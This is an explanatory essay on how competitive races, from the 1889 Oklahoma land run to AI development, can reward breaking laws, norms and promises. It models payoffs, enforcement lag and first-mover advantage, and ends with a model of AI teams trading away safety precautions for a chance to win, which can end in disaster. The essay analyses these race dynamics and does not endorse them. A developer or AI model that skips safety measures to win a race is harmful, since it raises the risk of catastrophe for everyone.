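# Why technological races can reward breaking moral and legal rules, and what could be done about it

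## What does it mean for a race to reward rule-breaking?

A race is a contest in which the reward depends on finishing, or staying, ahead of others. Companies race to release products, scientists to publish results, and states to build weapons. Most races have rules, and some take time to follow, such as running a safety test, getting a permit, or waiting for an agreed starting hour. If being first is worth enough, competitors who skip a slow rule can gain more than they lose by breaking it. Some researchers expect this gain to grow as technology moves faster. But rule-breaking can pay off with hardly any technology, as it did in the Oklahoma land run of 1889.

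### The land run of 1889

In March 1889 the United States Congress opened to settlers nearly 3,000 square miles of what is now central Oklahoma, which the Creek and Seminole nations had ceded. A qualified settler could claim up to 160 acres, and each tract went to whoever settled on it first. President Benjamin Harrison set the start for noon on April 22. Anyone who entered to occupy land before then lost the right to acquire any of it. People came to call this rule the "sooner clause", and those who broke it Sooners. In *Smith v. Townsend* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the clause as a way to treat settlers equally. It compared the law to a wall around the territory, and said that once the wall came down "it was a race between all outside".

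Many Sooners were in the territory legally before it opened to settlers. In *The Legal Sooners of 1889 in Oklahoma*, Chapman (1957) found records in the federal archives of railway workers, army teamsters, deputy marshals and land officials who were there for work and used their position to claim land. Two government inspectors reported about 300 people in and around the future town of Guthrie before the noon opening, and one inspector watched men finish surveying the town site before 11 a.m.

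Alexander Smith, whose case the Supreme Court decided, worked on the track of the Santa Fe railway and lived with his family in a tent beside the line at Edmond. The railway had posted a notice telling employees who wanted land to leave the district first, but Smith stayed. At noon by railway time, which ran about half an hour ahead of solar time, he moved his tent about 150 yards onto a quarter section (160 acres) and claimed it. Eddie Townsend reached the same tract at 1:20 p.m. Smith had a *head start*, the time an actor saves by not complying with a rule. He valued the land at $6,000, and Townsend, who eventually got it, paid the government $525. Whoever won such a tract would own it permanently, even if someone else would have farmed it better. This lasting benefit of having been first, apart from the quality of what the winner makes, is called a *first-mover advantage*.

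Smith's penalty came slowly. Townsend contested his claim in June 1889, the Secretary of the Interior ordered its cancellation in February 1891, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave the final ruling in 1893, four years after the run. The time between a breach and when its sanction takes effect is the *enforcement lag*, and other cases took much longer than Smith's. In *Payne v. Robertson* (1898), the Court disqualified a deputy marshal who had been inside the territory on duty. In *Potter v. Hall* (1903), it was still deciding whether an earlier visit to the territory counted against a settler.

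The sanction was not very heavy either. As Chapman points out, the sooner clause was not a penal statute. A Sooner who lost his case gave up only the claim and his right to any other land in the district. Lawyers call this sort of remedy *disgorgement*, because it takes away what the breach produced. The *expected penalty* (the size of a sanction multiplied by the chance that someone imposes it) was probably small compared with the value of a tract beside a railway station.

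A Sooner could also give up his claim before his case was decided. Ewers White, a deputy marshal, rode along the railway until noon on April 22, drove a board with his name on it into a quarter section near Oklahoma City and filed for the land the next morning. In July the local land officers recommended cancelling his claim. He appealed, but gave up the claim in November 1890 while the case was still pending, and Samuel Murphy filed for the land the same day. Chapman suspects that White had sold to the highest bidder. William McMichael had settled there in June 1889 and insisted that he was the only qualified claimant, but soldiers had already ejected him at White's request. He took his case against Murphy to the Supreme Court and lost in 1905.

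Nobody knows how many Sooners there were, or how many came out ahead. Two lawyers put the number at about 5,000 in a brief for the Smith case, including those with permission to be inside, in a district of some 10,000 quarter sections. In *Order and Disorder*, a study centred on the 1893 run, Turner (1993) mentions contemporary claims that as many as half of the successful settlers in 1889 were Sooners, but thinks these claims are probably exaggerated. One land office had an estimated 1,600 disputes on its docket in 1892. An inspector wrote two weeks after the run that "those who obeyed the law are beaten by the law-breakers in the race". However, he was a Republican reporting on a Democratic marshal, and plenty of law-breakers lost later. John Noble, the Interior Secretary, ruled in 1890 that a man who turned lawful presence into a head start forfeited his claim, and by Chapman's account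 he generally dealt severely with such men. Chapman thinks most of those who filed for land were wise to sell.

### The claim about technology

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to a period of very fast technological change. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that decades of progress happen in years. They think advanced AI will probably compress a century of technological development into less than a decade. Under the heading "New competitive pressures", they consider who might end such a decade ahead of their rivals.

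Some technologies, they argue, bring both growth and danger. The country or company most willing to take shortcuts on safety could grow faster than the rest, and even if no catastrophe follows, that growth rewards recklessness. A country that accepts ethical limits, such as protecting the environment or giving legal protection to digital beings (AI systems whose welfare might matter morally), could also fall behind one that doesn't. Where growth makes new resources valuable, including resources in space, the gains could go to whoever is most willing to grab them first. All this could favour "the least morally conscientious actors", and more conscientious ones might lower their own standards to keep up.

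MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a leader during an intelligence explosion might turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for instance by securing minerals, power sites or patents before others see how important they are. The prize for being first would then last longer than usual. Human deliberation and many institutions would not speed up along with the technology, which they compare to a century of ordinary progress during which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology moved ten times as fast and courts moved no faster, a case as long as Smith's would last through forty years' worth of development at the old pace.

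MacAskill and Moorhouse offer no data for the passage on competition, and they hedge almost every sentence of it with "could" or "might". They don't argue that faster progress would be worse overall. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit competition with much of human progress and expect buyers to prefer honest and reliable AI models. They also suggest that if the shared gains were very large, decision-makers who foresaw them might care much less about getting a slightly larger share. Any of these could weaken the pressure to cut corners, but the paper doesn't estimate which tendency would be stronger.

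### Laws, norms and promises

"Rule" can mean a law or regulation, a widely held moral norm, or a public promise. Different people enforce each, at different speeds.

When an official or an injured party complains that someone has broken a law, a court or agency weighs the evidence and can impose a sanction that the state can carry out by force. This makes law the strongest kind of rule, but often a slow one. Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the violation. Settlers in 1889 had to swear that they were not Sooners, but according to Chapman, the first man to file such an affidavit, Mark Cohn, was a Sooner.

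The people around an offender enforce moral norms without any official body, by criticising him, shunning him, or refusing to work or trade with him. They can do this within hours, but they can also lose interest or come to admire the winner. In Oklahoma, the norm was that everyone should get a fair start, and settlers protested loudly in the first month and petitioned the Interior Secretary. Yet Turner finds that even lawful homeseekers seemed to have a grudging respect for what the Sooners had accomplished, and in 1908 the University of Oklahoma named its football team the Sooners.

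A public promise binds only its maker, who can often revise it. Unless it has legal force, as a contract does, it is enforced only through reputation, because customers, employees, voters or allies who relied on it may withdraw their support if it is broken. President Harrison promised Congress in December 1889 that care would be taken that those who had entered unlawfully "do not secure the advantage they unfairly sought". His administration kept that promise in cases like Smith's, but too late to affect a Sooner who had already sold his claim at a good price.

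The same act can break one kind of rule and comply with another. Smith could legally live beside the railway, and he broke the law only by using that position to take land. By contrast, in 1893 the government opened the Cherokee Outlet, some six million acres in northern Oklahoma, and settlers who waited for the signal obeyed the law. But the government had pressed the Cherokees into selling, and in doing so, Turner writes, it ignored the clear requirements of its treaties and every standard of fairness. So competitors who broke the law did not necessarily act worse, morally, than those who complied.

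### How a race can produce more rule-breaking

If rule-breaking rises in a field after competition gets tougher, the cause might be an *incentive effect*, in which the same actor breaks more rules because the payoffs have changed. One inspector at Guthrie reported this impression, writing that the atmosphere before the run seemed to drive men who had been honest and honourable until then to seize whatever they could. Turner notes that Sooners were less prominent in the run of 1892, where good land was scarce and competition for it weaker, although they still took a significant amount of the better tracts. Different people may have turned up in 1892, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the prize changed anyone's conduct.

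Rule-breaking can also spread even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose one haulage firm keeps to the legal limits on driving hours and another never has. The firm that ignores the limits delivers sooner, wins more contracts and buys more lorries, until after ten years it owns most of the lorries on the road. A larger share of lorries are now driven beyond the legal hours, though neither firm has changed its habits. This is a *selection effect*, in which actors already willing to break rules grow faster and make up a larger share of the field. It becomes large only after several rounds of competition, because actors use early gains to fund later growth.

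In a *race to the bottom*, scrupulous actors lower their standards to keep up with others who have lowered theirs. The Cherokee Outlet run is an example. On the morning of the run, an army lieutenant let one group of settlers cross part of the Outlet to a starting point three miles inside it. People waiting nearby protested that this gave the group an unfair lead. They started to bolt several times, and about ten minutes before noon they broke through the line. A sergeant shot and killed one of them, John Hill, but the stampede went on. Settlers on the southern border set off too as soon as they saw the riders coming. Many of these people had waited for days, but they ran early because others had, or because they thought others were about to get ahead of them.

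These differences affect how rule-breaking can be reduced. Where changed payoffs have tempted ordinary people to break rules, removing the temptation should lead most of them to comply again. But a firm that grew large by breaking rules will still be large after the temptation is gone. People who broke a rule only to keep up with others may welcome a restraint that binds everyone, provided they believe everyone will be held to it.

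### Three statements to test

The claim that fast technological change rewards rule-breaking contains three separate statements, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

To test the claim that competition increases rule-breaking, one would compare similar people, firms or states under the same rules but different levels of rivalry. The land runs fit the claim but don't prove much, since nobody observed the same settlers without a race. The government did replace the race with a lottery when it opened new land in 1901. HistoryNet quotes Ethan Hitchcock, then Interior Secretary, on the "utter disregard of law and order" at the earlier openings. But Hitchcock wanted the change, and his complaint doesn't show how much of the disorder came from the race itself.

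Competition may tempt many people to break the rules but let few of them keep their gains. If cheats reliably lost what they took, later competitors would have good reason to wait for the signal. Finding out who gained requires tracing both the rule-breaker and the prize. If Chapman's suspicion is right, White left with Murphy's money. Murphy kept the land, and McMichael, who had a case against both of them, got nothing. One also has to count the losers, who are easier to overlook than the Sooners who ended up with land.

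The remaining statement is that as technology changes faster, competition produces more rule-breaking and the rule-breakers keep more of what they gain. The Oklahoma runs can't be used to test this, because all five took place between 1889 and 1895, with the same horses, wagons and trains. A proper test would compare fast-moving fields with slow-moving ones, or the same field before and after it sped up. The opposite could even be true, because in a field that changes quickly enough, the next technology may wipe out a lead before the leader has earned much from it.

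## Why would faster technological change make rule-breaking pay more?

Someone who breaks a rule to win a race usually gets the benefit early and the punishment late, if at all. Faster technological change could increase the benefit and reduce the punishment. It could also make the benefit disappear sooner, as much of the research on companies that entered a market first suggests. Listing what a rule-breaker gains and loses helps show which effect is larger.

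### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974), treated law-breaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, people become criminals because what they stand to gain and lose differs from other people's, not because their basic motives do. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder.

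In his formula, the offender gets an income Y from the offence whether or not a court convicts him. With probability p, a court convicts him and he suffers a punishment worth f in money. His expected gain is Y − pf, so if he is indifferent to risk, the offence pays whenever Y is larger than pf. For example, an offence that brings in $500 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $2,000 fine pays, because the expected penalty is $200.

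Becker cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich that seven serious crimes were less common in American states where conviction was more likely or punishment was heavier. The chance of conviction usually mattered more than the size of the punishment. This supports the idea that payoffs affect behaviour, though results for burglars and car thieves may not apply to companies or governments.

The formula needs a few changes to apply to a race, where breaking a rule only raises a racer's chance of winning the prize. V is the value of the prize, and D is the added chance of winning. If a company would win 30% of the time by complying and 40% of the time by skipping a safety test, D is 0.1. The chance of a sanction is q, and its size is F.

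The sanction arrives only after the enforcement lag, T years later. Money paid later costs less than money paid now, because the company can invest it in the meantime, and the discount rate r measures how much less it costs per year. The sanction can also lapse. The legislature may change the law, a president may pardon the offender, the company may go bankrupt, or the winner may have become too powerful to punish. Call the yearly rate at which this happens h. A breach then pays when

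D·V > q·F·exp(−(r+h)T)

The left side is the expected gain. The right side is the expected penalty, q·F, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the lag gets longer or as r or h rises.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100, D is 0.1, q is 0.5, F is 30 and the lag is three years. The expected gain from the breach is 10. An immediate sanction would cost 15 on average, so the breach wouldn't pay. If r+h is 0.1, the delay reduces that cost to 11.1, which is still more than the gain. If r+h is 0.3, the delay reduces it to 6.1, and the breach pays even though the fine and the chance of a sanction haven't changed. The breach starts to pay once r+h passes about 0.135 or, if r+h stays at 0.1, once the lag passes about four years.

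The inequality leaves out conscience. Becker allowed for it with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. Conscience would add an extra term to the right-hand side, and an actor for whom that term was large enough would comply whatever the other numbers were. A larger prize changes the behaviour only of people for whom the two sides were nearly equal, which is the incentive effect. People with no such scruples may have been breaking the rule already.

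### What growth does to a head start and a fine

Suppose a rule takes six months to follow. In an economy that grows by 5% a year, a company that skips the rule ends up about 2.5% ahead of an otherwise identical rival that follows it. If output doubled every four months, six months would be one and a half doublings, and the company would be ahead by a factor of 2.8. These numbers are illustrations, and no national economy has ever grown at anything like the faster rate.

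How much the larger gap matters depends on the prize. In both cases, the rival reaches the leader's present level six months later. If buyers only want a product that is good enough, the rival loses six months of sales either way. But if the outcome depends on relative strength, as in a war or an auction, being ahead by a factor of 2.8 could decide it, while a 2.5% lead would rarely matter.

Growth has an even larger effect on fines. A company that doubles in size every four months is 512 times as large after three years. If a fine fixed in money at the time of the breach would have taken 30% of the company's value then, it takes about 0.06% three years later. At 5% growth a year, the same fine would still take about 26%.

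The inequality gives the same result if the company can invest extra money at a return equal to its growth rate. Then r is about 2.1 a year, and three years of discounting reduce the expected penalty from 15 to about 0.03. However, a company that grows quickly because its whole market is growing may not be able to grow faster with more cash. Its discount rate would then be lower, and the fine would hurt more than its size suggests.

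Growth weakens other sanctions less. Three years in prison is as long for the head of a large company as for the head of a small one, and legislators can set fines as a share of turnover. In Oklahoma, the courts took away the land itself, regardless of what it was worth by then. But these sanctions, too, can lapse before they take effect, and fast growth could make that more likely. A company that becomes 512 times as large has more money for lawyers and lobbyists, and the government may have come to depend on its products.

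### Why repeated dealings might stop restraining people

People keep many promises and moral norms without a court to enforce them, partly because they expect to deal with the same people again. Game theorists have worked out when this expectation is enough. Suppose two companies promise each other to test every product before release. If both keep the promise, each earns 3 per product. If one secretly skips a test while the other keeps its word, the one that skipped earns 5 on that product. The other then stops cooperating, and both earn 1 on every later product. Game theorists call these payoffs the reward (3), the temptation (5) and the punishment (1).

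The companies also care less about later products than about the current one, and they can't be sure there will be any later ones. Suppose a payoff on the next product counts for w times as much as the same payoff now, where w is between 0 and 1. Keeping the promise forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1−w). Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 on each later product, or 5 + w/(1−w). Comparing the two gives the condition for cooperation to hold:

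w ≥ (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment)

Here the right side is 2/4, so each company must give the next product at least half the weight of the current one.

A race that may end soon makes this condition harder to satisfy. If there is only a 40% chance that the companies will still be competing when the next product is due, w can't be higher than 0.4, and the promise fails. If both know which product will be the last, neither has any reason to test that one. Skipping tests on the product before it then loses them no future cooperation, so neither has a reason to test that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier product.

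A large prize has a similar effect. If skipping one test could bring in 20, the required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.89. The required weight also rises if the winner no longer needs the others. If a company became so dominant that it would still earn 3 after everyone refused to work with it, the required weight would be 1, which no company reaches if it discounts the future at all. This is the permanent dominance that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about.

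Faster technology can also strengthen cooperation. If companies release products every month instead of every year, the next release is closer and counts for more. At a discount rate of 10% a year, w rises from about 0.9 to 0.99. If the race has no foreseeable end and companies notice a broken promise before the next release, they could keep their promises better than companies in a slower industry. Speed weakens cooperation when it brings the end of the race closer, or when cheating takes longer to discover than a product takes to build.

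### The pacing problem

Laws might restrain people when reputation doesn't, but a new technology often arrives before lawmakers have dealt with the last one. This is known as the pacing problem. Marchant (2011) argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology is developing at an accelerating pace while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often gridlocked, regulations have become rigid, and court cases move very slowly.

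As a result, Marchant writes, some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight. But if no law covers a new product, its maker can legally release it, however harmful it is, although doing so may break a moral norm. So a gap in the law can increase harm without increasing law-breaking.

An outdated law gives companies a stronger reason to break it. The law may require months of testing for dangers that the new product doesn't have, so complying delays a company and protects nobody. An inspector may not know how to apply the law to the new product, so a sanction is less likely. And the company may reasonably hope that the legislature will change the law before its case comes to court. In the inequality, D goes up, q goes down and h goes up. People may also think less badly of a company that ignores such a rule, which weakens the moral norm of obeying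 the law.

Lawmakers sometimes try to avoid the problem by writing laws that don't mention any particular technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, argued in 2007 that such drafting might treat existing technologies properly but is ineffective once technology changes. She thinks solving the problem requires legal institutions that keep treating technologies fairly and effectively as they evolve.

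The pacing problem is easy to overstate, because general laws on fraud, negligence or theft apply to a new product from its first day. Lying to investors about an AI system is the same offence as lying to them about a gold mine. For these laws, the only difficulty is the enforcement lag, which was already long in Alexander Smith's case.

### How long first movers stay ahead

The calculations so far have kept the prize at 100 no matter how fast technology moves. Keeping it fixed is doubtful if the next technology can soon wipe out a lead.

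UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) describes a 2005 *Harvard Business Review* article in which Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla found about as many studies against first-mover advantages as for them. They concluded that pioneers had the best chance of thriving where the market evolved slowly and there were no important technological advances. A later review, *Entry Timing Strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013), explains why. A company that enters early invests in the technology of the day and is tied to it, while later entrants can use newer technology to make a better product.

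Marvin Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010) lists several other advantages that followers have. A pioneer pays to teach buyers what the product is for and to find out which designs fail. A follower can wait until most customers have settled on one design and then copy it.

Several studies fit this argument. European mobile phone companies that had pioneered second-generation (2G) networks had larger market shares and higher profits, but they lost both advantages when 3G arrived, according to UCLA Anderson Review's account of Gómez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016). This is close to the right test because it follows the same companies through a change of technology. Giarratana and Fosfuri (2007), cited by Fosfuri and colleagues, found no evidence of first-mover advantages in security software, a turbulent industry.

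Even without fast change, pioneers often do badly. Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well." Golder and Tellis (1993) found that nearly half of pioneers failed. They also found that earlier researchers had overlooked many of these failures and counted later companies as the pioneers. Boulding and Christen (2003) found that going first lowered long-run profits on average.

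Not all of this evidence applies to rule-breaking. Many pioneers failed because they were exploring a market that nobody understood yet. A company that skips a safety test to beat a rival to a well-known goal faces that problem less, if at all. Most of these studies also compare pioneers with followers, and the two groups may differ in skill. To know what a rule-breaker gains from a head start, we need to compare its results with how the same company would have done without one. Cirik and Makadok (2023) proposed making that comparison, but research has generally not done so yet.

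In the hard-disk industry, according to Fosfuri and colleagues, early entry helped only companies with strong technology. Early entrants with weak technology were less likely to survive than other companies, including late entrants. So a company with weak technology may not benefit from ignoring a rule to enter six months sooner.

The clearest figures on short leads come from AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a capabilities index. In July 2026, it published Jaeho Lee's analysis of how long each model had led the index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leading model stayed ahead for about seven weeks. No model after GPT-4 led for more than 98 days.

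Leads got shorter at about the time progress sped up, as Suarez and Lanzolla would predict. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. But The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) points out that competition also became much fiercer. More capable rivals would shorten leads even if technology moved no faster.

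The seven-week figure probably understates how long an advantage lasts. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. It also counts models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and was replaced by the company's o1, which led for 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Countries can stay ahead for longer. According to Epoch AI, every model to top the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models were an average of seven months behind. The American lead could be due to better chips or more money and have little to do with having been first.

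Rivals catch up fairly quickly. In another comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A developer that reaches a new level of ability first can expect a free alternative about four months later.

Short leads do have one effect that works against Suarez and Lanzolla's argument. If a model typically leads for seven weeks, a company that holds back its best model for six months of testing may see three or four newer models take the lead before it releases anything. By the time its product is ready to sell, it is out of date. So faster change can make being first less valuable while also making companies that follow a slow rule fall further behind. This matters most when rivals are ignoring the rule, because if everyone waited six months, nobody would fall behind.

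### When a lead feeds on itself

In *First mover advantage*, Lieberman says that a first mover's advantage lasts only if at least one of four conditions holds. The company may have technology it can keep to itself, or it may have taken scarce resources before anyone else. Its customers may find it difficult or expensive to switch. Or its product may have network effects, which make it more attractive as more people use it.

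As Lieberman says, fast technological change weakens the first of these because rivals get more chances to leapfrog the leader. He also thinks that taking resources early seldom brings a large advantage in practice. This counts against MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about minerals and power sites, although his evidence comes from ordinary markets and they are considering a scenario in which such resources suddenly become far more valuable.

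Switching costs can help a leader whose product is no longer the best. Gómez and Maicas (2011), whom Fosfuri and colleagues cite, found that these costs helped to explain the success of early entrants in European telecommunications. But the pioneers in that industry lost their advantages with 3G, so switching costs may not protect a leader when a new generation of technology arrives. Network effects look stronger, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that they seem to make popular social media and online gaming platforms hard to beat, even for fast followers. They also make it riskier to go first, because a company that misjudges what users want will struggle to change course.

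AI could add another kind of feedback. If the leading developer's AI systems do much of the research for the next generation, a small lead could grow by itself, as it might in an intelligence explosion. The short leads on Epoch AI's index don't look like this, but the index dates each lead from a model's release, so it would miss any stronger models that companies are using internally.

To compare these possibilities, it helps to split the prize into yearly earnings. Suppose a lead earns v a year at first. Its value fades at a rate k as rivals catch up, and grows at a rate a because the lead feeds on itself. As long as r + k is larger than a, the whole prize is worth

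V = v / (r + k − a)

With v at 25, r at 0.05, k at 0.2 and no feedback, V is 100, as before. If k rises to 5, the lead loses half its value in about seven weeks, and V drops to about 5. The table shows how this affects the decision when D, q, F and T stay the same. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | r | h | k | a | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
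| Lasting lead, sanction rarely lapses | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 11.1 | No |
| Lasting lead, sanction often lapses | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 6.1 | Yes |
| Short lead | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.1 | No |
| Short lead, money doubles every four months | 2.08 | 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Rivals catch up as fast, but the lead feeds on itself | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 4.8 | 10 | 6.1 | Yes |

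Suarez and Lanzolla's argument holds in the third case, where rivals catch up quickly, the lead doesn't help the leader stay ahead, and the company will still exist and care about the fine when it arrives. Faster technology then makes rule-breaking pay less. This probably describes many ordinary markets where companies can copy each other's products.

In the last case, feedback can restore the prize's value only if it is very strong. Because rivals catch up so quickly, feedback would have to double the lead's earnings about every seven and a half weeks to make the lead worth 100 again. Weaker feedback would be enough where rivals take years to catch up, as they might on a social network. If a winner can take something permanently, such as a tract of land, it doesn't matter how soon others catch up with its methods.

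In the fourth case, the breach pays even though the lead is short and isn't self-reinforcing. The company makes a small gain within weeks and can invest it at once, while the fine arrives three years later, when it hardly matters. So rapid growth can reward rule-breaking even when being first brings no lasting advantage. But this works only if the fine is a fixed sum and extra money buys extra growth. Epoch AI's index can't show which of the last three cases comes closest to the AI industry, because it records which model led and for how long, but not what the lead earned or whether it helped to build the next model.

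## How does rule-breaking spread among competitors?

In the Cherokee Outlet, settlers set off early because they could see others riding ahead. When breaking a rule lets a company charge less, its lower prices can put the same pressure on a rival that never sees the violation. The rival may copy the company, or it may refuse and lose market share until it is only a minor competitor. Economists have modelled both outcomes, as well as cases where fiercer competition reduces rule-breaking.

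### When a rival cuts its costs

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer argues that people sometimes blame greed for conduct that spreads because of competition. He assumes that business owners value ethical behaviour and, as with any normal good, buy more of it as their income rises. If a competitor lowers its costs through a practice that society condemns and then cuts its prices, an owner has to cut his own prices to keep his customers. His income falls, so he becomes less willing to pay for ethical behaviour and may adopt the practice too.

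Suppose a shoemaker could earn $120,000 a year by employing children, but earns $100,000 because he employs only adults. Refusing to employ children costs him a sixth of his possible income. Then his rivals hire children and the price of shoes drops, so he could now earn $50,000 with children or $30,000 with adults. Refusing still costs him $20,000 a year, but that is now two-fifths of his possible income. He may start hiring children even though he disapproves of child labour as much as ever.

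Child labour is one of Shleifer's examples. He assumes that children are cheaper to hire than adults, even allowing for their lower productivity, so a firm that hires them can undercut one that doesn't. Families also compete. If one family gets ahead of its neighbours by sending its children to work, the neighbours have a reason to do the same. Either kind of competition alone could bring children into the labour force.

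Competition between firms spreads bribery only when the bribes lower costs. Some officials demand extra money for a permit that the firm is entitled to, which raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain. Other officials take a bribe in return for a lower tax or tariff, which Shleifer and Robert Vishny call corruption "with theft" because the state loses money it is owed. An importer who pays a small bribe instead of a large tariff can charge less than an honest importer. Both the importer and the official gain, so neither has a reason to tell the police, and the chance of a sanction in the payoff inequality is low.

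Corruption can also spread through selection. In some countries, Shleifer writes, senior officials auction off the posts that bring in the most bribes. Honest candidates can't afford these posts because they wouldn't take bribes to earn the money back, so the posts go to the people who can collect the most. Shleifer thinks this might explain why bribes that raise firms' costs are also common.

Shleifer's example closest to a technology race is the manipulation of company earnings during the technology bubble. A company that reported faster growth could push up its share price, raise money more cheaply and use its shares to buy other companies. He thinks that some young technology companies might not have survived without creative accounting, and that established companies with low share prices risked a takeover. Much of this accounting was misleading but legal, though at least some companies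 broke the law.

Shleifer uses the examples to show that competition could explain the conduct, but he doesn't test this by comparing more and less competitive markets. He allows that greed may also contribute. He adds that condemned practices aren't always harmful. A child who can't work may go hungry, and a bribe may get a small business past an unreasonable regulation.

### Does getting richer solve the problem?

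Shleifer doubts that the usual remedies can do much against competitive pressure to break rules. Some economists expect customers to punish bad conduct eventually, but he replies that "in the short run people want cheaper shoes". A subcontractor that refuses to hire children may go out of business before public opinion turns. Boycotts and moral appeals work better on companies with profits to spare, such as Nike, whose brand lets it charge more. Where no company has spare profits, even a manager who agrees with the critics can't afford to do what they ask. Governments can ban a practice, but Shleifer expects them to fail most of the time against cost-cutting competition, especially where the state is weak.

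Even so, Shleifer thinks competition probably makes behaviour more ethical in the long run. It drives innovation and growth, and people in richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through the governments they fund. Moral pressure and regulation therefore work better in rich countries. Drawing on work by Benjamin Friedman, he adds that as people get richer, loyalty to their own group gives way to an ethic that includes more people and values cooperation.

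This defence is weaker if the harm comes before the wealth. Someone who worked in a factory at age eight gains little from a ban on child labour fifty years later. Society might still benefit overall, because later generations would be richer and better protected. But if breaking a safety rule causes a catastrophe that ends growth or kills most people, society never becomes rich enough to pay for better conduct.

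For harms that society can survive, faster growth might help Shleifer's case. If a country needs to become four times as rich before its people insist on a ban, that takes about 28 years at 5% growth but only eight months if output doubles every four months. But a ban also needs inspectors and courts, and people need time to change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect any of this to speed up along with technology. The new wealth also has to reach the people who would insist on better conduct. If most of it goes to whoever won the race, everyone else may be no more able to pay for ethical conduct than before.

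### How the fine changes the result

Fiercer competition doesn't always lead to more rule-breaking once the law imposes a fine, although Shleifer's argument suggests that it should. In *Competitive Pressure and Corporate Crime* (2016), Florian Baumann and Tim Friehe combine Becker's model of crime with a standard model of competition, in which firms sit around a circle and compete hardest for the customers between them. Firms can break the law to lower their production costs. Competition gets fiercer if more firms join the circle or if customers start to see the firms' products as closer substitutes.

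The effect of competition on crime depends on how the law sets the fine. With a fixed fine, crime falls when there are more firms, but it can rise or fall when their products are closer substitutes. With a fine proportional to profits, either change always increases crime.

New competitors can make breaking the law unprofitable by reducing each firm's sales. Suppose breaking the law saves a firm $2 per unit and carries a fixed expected penalty of $1,500. If the firm sells 1,000 units, it saves $2,000 and comes out $500 ahead. If so many competitors enter that it sells only 500 units, it saves $1,000, which is less than the expected penalty.

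Now suppose the expected penalty is 30% of profits. A firm that earns $10 a unit honestly could earn $12 by breaking the law, but the penalty would reduce that to $8.40, so it complies. If competition reduces the honest profit to $2 a unit, breaking the law raises it to $4, or $2.80 after the penalty. Breaking the law is now more profitable than complying, because the penalty shrank with profits while the saving from breaking the law stayed at $2 a unit. These numbers leave out the extra customers that a firm with lower prices attracts, which could be especially important when products are close substitutes.

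This complicates the previous section's point that a fine based on turnover would keep up with a growing company. A fine based on profits would also grow with a successful company, but a company still losing money to win a race would pay nothing. Baumann and Friehe consider only the law, so their result doesn't cover moral norms or promises that carry no fine.

### Races that could end in disaster

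The firms described so far gained by cutting costs. In a race, firms can also gain by saving time, and the danger they create may fall on everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has no laws, and each team chooses how many precautions to take, so a team that skimps on them breaks a rule only if a moral norm or its own promise requires them.

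Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

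The three researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win. But there was already a 1/n chance that it would win, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

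s = μ / (e·n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless, while a shortcut improves its chances as much as before. This is why more teams make the race more dangerous.

The table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's formulas for an example in which μ is 3 and e is 1.

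| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

Knowing how strong the teams are raises the danger because it helps a team judge when a shortcut is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can win only if the others are weak too, so it takes more risk. If all the teams know each other's strength, the strongest always wins, but the smaller its lead, the more it has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

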